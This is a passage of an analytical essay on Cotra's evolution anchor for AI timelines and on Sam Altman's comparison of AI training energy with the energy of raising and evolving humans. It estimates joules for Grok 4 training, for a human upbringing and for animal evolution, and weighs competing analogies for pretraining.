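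The essayist Gwern Branwen has called the bound vacuous. Even if it is true, it excludes nothing that anyone is considering. Under the bound, transformative AI should need no more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, while developers were deciding between budgets of perhaps 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A forecaster can use the bound to answer people who think that no amount of computation would ever be enough, but not to decide whether to expect transformative AI in 2030 or 2080.

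### How the anchor has fared

Training runs have grown quickly but still use far less computation than the anchor. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the nervous systems in Cotra's estimate would match Grok 4's training computation in 50 seconds. Some leading models used less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the later stages of training. Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

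These models can already do long pieces of skilled work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at some software tasks that would take a person years, if the results were easy to check and the work needed little originality. Other work is harder for them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led its capabilities index.

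Cotra estimated the computation required with 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to include later improvements. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run of Grok 4's size in 2026 would be equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is above the lifetime anchor's median, close to the bottom of the neural-network range and more than eleven orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. If models trained at roughly this scale turn out to be transformative, the evolution anchor will have been far too high as an estimate, though still correct as an upper bound.

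The threefold rate comes from Astral Codex Ten's retrospective of February 2026, which attributes most of the forecast's error to underestimated progress in algorithms. Cotra expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, where researchers had already found many of the easy improvements, and then assumed an even slower rate. Including the growth in computing power, the report implied that effective computation would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 700. With corrected growth rates, a later version of the model predicts human-level AI in 2030.

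The forecast date would have been about as wrong without the evolution anchor. According to the retrospective, the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and keeping only the medium-horizon neural network barely changes the result. (The retrospective gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's figure was 10⁴¹.) The cancellation is not evidence for either extreme, since two badly wrong guesses can also cancel out.

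Critics of the report have a mixed record too. The retrospective finds that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not arrived by early 2026, although he was right that AI would come sooner than the 2050s. It gives more credit to Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who argued that the complicated model really depended on one or two growth rates. If computing power keeps growing exponentially, it will eventually meet any requirement, even that of simulating animal evolution. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky wrote that he believed the report's late dates had steered the funder's grants at the expense of sounder views, and he invited readers to prove him wrong.

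Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. 80000_Hours (2026) published an interview with her in February, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, in which she saw a good chance that by 2050 the world would differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. Ahuja and Schmidt wrote in 2023 that the biological anchors mattered less than before, because forecasters could now extrapolate from the performance of actual models.

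A developer is also unlikely to reach 10⁴¹ FLOP by continuing the present trend. If the largest training run kept growing fivefold each year, it would reach that total in about 20 years. Even if chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year until then, the run would need about 2.4 × 10²⁶ joules, as much as the Earth receives in sunlight in 45 years.

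## Whether the figure belongs beside the energy of pretraining

At an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Sam Altman answered a question about AI's electricity use, according to *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). He replied, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He meant 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time, and then added the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived, who learned to avoid predators and worked out science.

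Gizmodo granted that civilisation has used a sizable amount of energy, but reported that Altman's remarks were poorly received on social media. In the longer quotation that Tom's Hardware printed, Altman reasonably objected to people comparing the energy of training a model with the energy a human needs to answer one question. Training prepares a model for all its later work, so it should be compared with whatever prepared the person. That could mean one upbringing, 100 billion lives or everything since the first neuron, and these totals span more than 17 orders of magnitude.

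### The energy of a training run

*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers have not disclosed the full training energy of several recent leading models. One of the best-documented outside estimates is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the training took 246 million hours of work by H100 chips, each drawing up to 700 watts. It multiplied the chips' maximum energy use by 2.03 to include other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because the average draw during training is about three-quarters of the peak. The result is about 310 million kilowatt-hours, or 1.1 × 10¹⁵ joules. Ostrovsky writes that this would power a town of 4,000 Americans for a year. The number of chip-hours is based on vague public statements by xAI, so the true figure could be quite different.

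Epoch AI does not say how much of this went to pretraining. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies reportedly use more computation on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. If that was true of Grok 4, its pretraining used less than 155 million kilowatt-hours. A factor of two makes no difference to the comparison with evolution.

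Better records exist for a family of smaller, open Swiss models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) estimates their energy use by multiplying logged chip-hours by an assumed 560 watts per chip. Pretraining the previous version from scratch took roughly 5 million kilowatt-hours, about a sixtieth of Grok 4's total.

Both estimates leave out experiments and abandoned models, whereas the total for evolution includes every animal that failed to breed. The logged training runs for the new Apertus models used about 1.1 million kilowatt-hours, but the chip time allocated to the whole project corresponds to about 5 million. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs make up less than a quarter of the research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers. If xAI divided its computing in the same way, developing Grok 4 took more than 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours.

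Newer models have probably used more energy than Grok 4. Ostrovsky finds that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled each year, so the largest runs of late 2026 may have used two or three times as much. The comparisons below use 1.1 × 10¹⁵ joules, which could be ten times too low without changing the conclusions about evolution.

### Totals by whose energy counts

A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours by the age of 20. Altman counted all the food a person eats in that time, which comes to about 17,000 kilowatt-hours at 2,000 kilocalories a day. This is somewhat too high because children eat less. Training Grok 4 took as much energy as about 88,000 brains use by the age of 20, or as about 18,000 people get from food by that age.

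For everyone who has ever lived, Altman's 100 billion people need an average lifespan. Many died in infancy, so 30 years is a reasonable assumption:

*100 billion people × 20 watts × 30 years ≈ 2 × 10²¹ joules*

The energy used by brains in the human lineage since its split from chimpanzees is harder to estimate, because the sizes of early populations are largely guesswork. If 100,000 individuals were alive at any one time for 7 million years, with brains that used 10 watts on average, their brains would have used about 2 × 10²⁰ joules, a tenth as much as those of the 100 billion people. A population of a million would raise that to 2 × 10²¹ joules and double the lineage's total.

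| Whose energy | Nervous systems (joules) | Whole bodies (joules) | Nervous-system energy, in Grok 4 training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, to age 20 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 1/88,000 |
| Everyone who has ever lived | 2 × 10²¹ | 10²² | 1.8 million |
| The human lineage since the split from chimpanzees | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 10²² | 2 million |
| All animals over 600 million years | 6 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ | 5 trillion |

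All nervous systems together used 7 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁸ joules, as much as 600 billion to 45 trillion training runs. So training the model used far more energy than one person and far less than any of the larger groups. In his remark, Altman moves from the top row to the second, and the word "evolution" may make listeners think of the last.

The gap looks wider in operations than in joules. Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4, while the estimate of evolution's energy use is 5 trillion times the energy used in that training. Most of the difference arises because chips use far more energy per operation than brains do, assuming the usual estimate of a brain's speed.

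One could also count more than one person but far fewer than all of humanity. If only one person in 100,000 learns to do well something a model can do, producing one such expert means raising about 100,000 people, which takes about as much brain energy as training Grok 4. But counting all that energy toward the expert would be hard to defend, because the other 99,999 people also have lives and jobs.

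### What a newborn inherits

Those who would count evolution's energy argue that natural selection did most of the training of the human brain and that childhood only finishes it. On this view, leaving evolution out would be like counting only the energy used in the last week of a model's training.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the example of a newborn zebra in an October 2025 interview with Patel (*Andrej Karpathy*). A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned this by trial and error, so the ability must come largely from its genes. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way for engineers to give a model some built-in knowledge and ability before it starts learning from its own attempts.

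Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar point to Patel in *Dario Amodei* (February 2026). A language model starts as random numbers, while a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular senses and muscles. Amodei thinks this may help explain why models need trillions of words and people do not. Even a person who heard or read 50,000 words a day would reach only about 365 million by age 20. Patel says Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is tens of thousands of times as many.

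Amodei places pretraining between human learning and human evolution, and the energy figures fall in the same order. Training Grok 4 took about five orders of magnitude more energy than a human brain uses while growing up, and almost thirteen orders of magnitude less than all past nervous systems used. However, energy use does not show what kind of learning took place, and training the same model on more efficient chips would use less energy.

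The evidence for inherited ability is strongest for skills that animals have needed for a long time. Sutskever argues that evolution has equipped people well for vision, hearing and movement. He recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had seen little of the world. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours draws on that inheritance as well as the lessons.

It is more doubtful that evolution gave people specific knowledge of language, mathematics and programming. Mathematics and programming are too recent for selection to have prepared people for them specifically, yet people learn them from far fewer examples than models need. Sutskever concludes that people may have a better general method of learning. That weakens the idea that evolution stored specific knowledge in the brain, but it is no reason to leave out the energy evolution spent, since the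 general method must have evolved too.

Sutskever also suggests that evolution gave people a built-in sense of what is going well or badly. He describes a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man still spoke fluently and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thinks a model might acquire something equivalent from pretraining, though he is not sure. If it cannot, the trained model lacks part of what evolution used energy to produce, and the two totals are the energy used to produce different things.

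### Learning within a lifetime

On the opposing view, training a model corresponds to one person's learning. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* gives the example of a program that learns to play the video game Pac-Man. An inner algorithm takes the screen as input and chooses moves, while an outer algorithm edits the inner one to improve its play. In human evolution, the brain was the inner algorithm and natural selection was the outer one.

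The comparison with Pac-Man fails because a brain also changes itself. Learning to read changes the strengths of a child's synapses, much as training changes a model's adjustable numbers. On this reading, the genome corresponds to the program that engineers write to set up the training, childhood to the training, and evolution to the research that produced the program.

Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, stresses that brains update much faster than evolution does. Even if a brain adjusts itself only twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while selection slightly changes the balance of genes once. If generations had averaged one year over 600 million years, one person's brain would make twice as many updates by the age of 20 as there were generations in the whole period. The two kinds of update are very different,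 but a brain's repeated small corrections look much more like the training of a model than selection does.

Patel raised a related objection with Karpathy, that evolution passes on a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy largely agreed, but answered that during pretraining a model both picks up facts and develops general procedures for learning from whatever text a user gives it. He considers the procedures more valuable and suspects that the store of facts holds models back. Only the procedures resemble what evolution provided, and nobody has separated the energy used to develop them from the energy used to memorise facts.

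Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, denies that pretraining supplies a useful starting point. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. He argued that animals learn by acting and seeing the consequences, and that nature has no process in which a teacher supplies the correct action. Patel replied that children imitate adults, and that Arctic hunters have to copy their elders to learn the many steps in catching and preparing a seal. Sutton accepted the example but regarded such imitation as a small addition to trial and error.

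Given their disagreement, the lifetime comparison looks better than the evolutionary one, though still imperfect. Sutskever said he did not think pretraining had a human counterpart. When Patel suggested childhood and evolution, Sutskever saw similarities to each and said that pretraining is meant to do the job of both. If he is right, that is a reason to count some of evolution's energy, but it doesn't show how to calculate how much.

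### What 750 megabytes can hold

The size of the genome limits what evolution can have passed on. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each of which can be one of four, so a letter carries at most two bits:

*3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes*

The human genome takes up about 750 megabytes at two bits per letter. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes uses a full byte for each letter.) The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. That is nearly 190 times as much as the genome, which also encodes the rest of the body.

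A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, or about 17,000 for every bit in the genome. The genome therefore cannot list the strength of each connection and can only encode rules for growing the brain and for changing its connections with experience. A child's knowledge of a particular language, for example, has to come from outside the genome.

Still, a short message can take a lot of work to find. A 100-bit password fits in 13 bytes, but guessing it could take 10³⁰ attempts. Evolution may likewise have needed an enormous search to find a short set of good rules. Sutskever describes the inheritance as "a small amount of the most useful information possible", and some researchers want to make artificial networks start from something similarly compact. The Transmitter reports that a "genomic bottleneck", which would force a network to grow from a short description, could help it learn from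 far less data.

The genome's size is therefore a good argument against the idea that evolution supplied ready-made knowledge, but it does little to justify ignoring the energy evolution used. If all 6 × 10²⁷ joules went into the human genome, evolution used 10¹⁸ joules per bit. Pretraining the first version of Apertus took about 15 joules per bit of its finished models, at 16 bits per adjustable number. But the figure for the genome includes the energy used in the evolution of every animal on Earth.

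### Energy that also produced every other animal

Most of the 6 × 10²⁷ joules went to crustaceans, fish, insects and worms that were not ancestors of humans. After the ancestors of insects and vertebrates split, selection among insects changed insect genomes and affected human ancestors only indirectly, because insects were food, competitors or carriers of disease. Attributing the whole total to the human brain is like attributing the electricity used by every AI program ever run to Grok 4.

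A narrower count would include only the populations from which humans descend. Their size is unknown, but suppose they averaged 10 million animals, each with a nervous system that used as much power as a 10-gram fish's, about 0.00024 watts:

*10⁷ animals × 0.00024 watts × 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ joules*

This is less than a hundred-millionth of the total for all animals, and less than the energy used by the brains of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. It still includes the animals in each population that failed, such as those that died before breeding. If there were a thousand times as many ancestors, the total would be 5 × 10²² joules, still only about 1/130,000 of the figure for all animals.

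An estimate of the energy used by an undirected search still has to include the other branches, but an estimate of the energy that went into this particular brain does not. A narrower count reduces the difference between evolution and pretraining, but evolution still used more energy, since 5 × 10¹⁹ joules is about 40,000 times the energy used to train Grok 4.

Developers use electricity for training to produce a model, whereas the animals would have used their energy whether or not any descendant became intelligent.

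### Text by evolved writers

Language models also start with an inheritance. Karpathy points out that developers train them to imitate what people have put on the internet, and he describes the result as more like a ghost than an animal. Sutskever calls the training text "the whole world as projected by people onto text". People with evolved brains wrote that text, so a model that learns from it benefits indirectly from the same 600 million years of evolution.

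Writing the training data also took energy. If people write 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, an hour, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens took 15 billion hours to write. At 20 watts, the writers' brains would have used about 300 million kilowatt-hours, almost exactly the estimate for training Grok 4. The match is a coincidence, and the figure would be lower if much of the text was duplicated or written by machines. But it shows that the energy used to write the data can be as large as the energy used to train on it.

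Anyone who adds evolution to the human side should therefore add it to the model's side too. The person's total becomes 6 × 10²⁷ joules plus 1.3 × 10¹⁰, and the model's becomes 6 × 10²⁷ plus 1.1 × 10¹⁵. These totals differ by about two parts in ten trillion, so the model and the person seem equally efficient. But the difference in joules is unchanged, because the model still took 1.1 × 10¹⁵ joules of new electricity and the person's brain still used a tiny fraction of that.

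A system that learned entirely from its own experience, as Sutton recommends, would depend less on human writing, but people would still have designed its hardware and algorithms, so evolution would remain part of its history. The strongest argument against Altman's comparison is that the energy evolution spent contributed to both humans and AI systems, because this holds whichever analogy for pretraining turns out to be right.

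### Dividing an inherited cost

Even if the human side of the comparison includes evolution's energy, no single person should be assigned all of it. Divided equally among the 100 billion people who have ever lived, 6 × 10²⁷ joules comes to 6 × 10¹⁶ joules each, or 17 billion kilowatt-hours. That is about 54 times the energy used to train Grok 4.

Other animals also inherited the results of evolution, so the energy could just as well be divided among them too. Dividing it equally among the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ animals alive today, nearly all of them nematodes, gives each one about 3.3 kilowatt-hours, which is what a human brain uses in a week. Dividing it in proportion to the power of each living nervous system gives a person about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ joules, or the energy of 120 training runs. A person's share therefore depends heavily on the rule used, and biology provides no reason to prefer one rule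 over another.

If evolution's energy is divided among all the people and animals that inherit its results, each birth lowers the average share without saving any energy. The number of future people and animals is unknown, so the final share can't be calculated.

The energy used to train a model is much easier to divide among its uses, because the developer can count them. If Grok 4 gave a trillion answers, each answer's share of the training energy would be 0.31 watt-hours. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

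The energy of an upbringing can be spread over a career in the same way. A brain uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours by age 20, which over 80,000 working hours adds about 44 watt-hours to the 20 it uses during each hour of work. The total, 64 watt-hours, is enough for a little over 100 chatbot answers. The same calculation for the whole body gives about 310 watt-hours per hour of work, enough for about 500 answers.

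### Which question each comparison answers

Altman's preferred comparison, between a trained person and a trained model, suits the question of how much energy one answer takes. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports Altman's June 2025 figure of 0.34 watt-hours for a ChatGPT query, which predates GPT-5. Ostrovsky's figure is 0.6 watt-hours. A human brain uses the first amount in about a minute and the second in just under two, so the chatbot uses less energy if a person would need more than two minutes to write the answer. Altman's claim that AI has probably caught up is plausible for ordinary written answers, though AI agents use substantially more energy on longer tasks.

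This may be consistent with The Transmitter's estimate that a conversation with a chatbot needs at least 100 times the brain's power, because the computer can finish sooner. A computer that draws 2,000 watts for one second uses the same energy as a 20-watt brain working for 100 seconds.

The result changes if the person would be alive anyway and only the extra energy used for thinking counts. Effortful thought raises the brain's consumption by only about 5%, or one watt, so answering a question for two minutes adds 0.03 watt-hours. By this measure, the chatbot saves energy only when the person would otherwise have to think for more than half an hour.

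Comparing a training run with an upbringing instead shows how much energy it takes to prepare one system or one person for work. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, include learning over a lifetime when they write that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than AI. The figures for Grok 4 support this, since its training used almost five orders of magnitude more energy than an upbringing. The comparison favours people less once the model is in use, because a developer can run many copies after training it once, while every person has to grow up separately.

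The total for all past humans is useful for comparing AI as a whole with humanity as a whole. At their late-2025 capacity of about 30 gigawatts, the world's AI data centres would need about 2,100 years to use as much energy as all human brains have used. The brains of people alive today use about 160 gigawatts, roughly five times that capacity. Neither comparison measures the efficiency of a particular model.

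The total of 6 × 10²⁷ joules is relevant only to a question about finding intelligence without any existing intelligence to copy. A training run does not find intelligence this way, since people designed the program and wrote the text. The interviewer in New Delhi had asked about the electricity AI needs now. Neither raising another child nor training another model repeats evolution, so evolution adds nothing to the energy either one needs.
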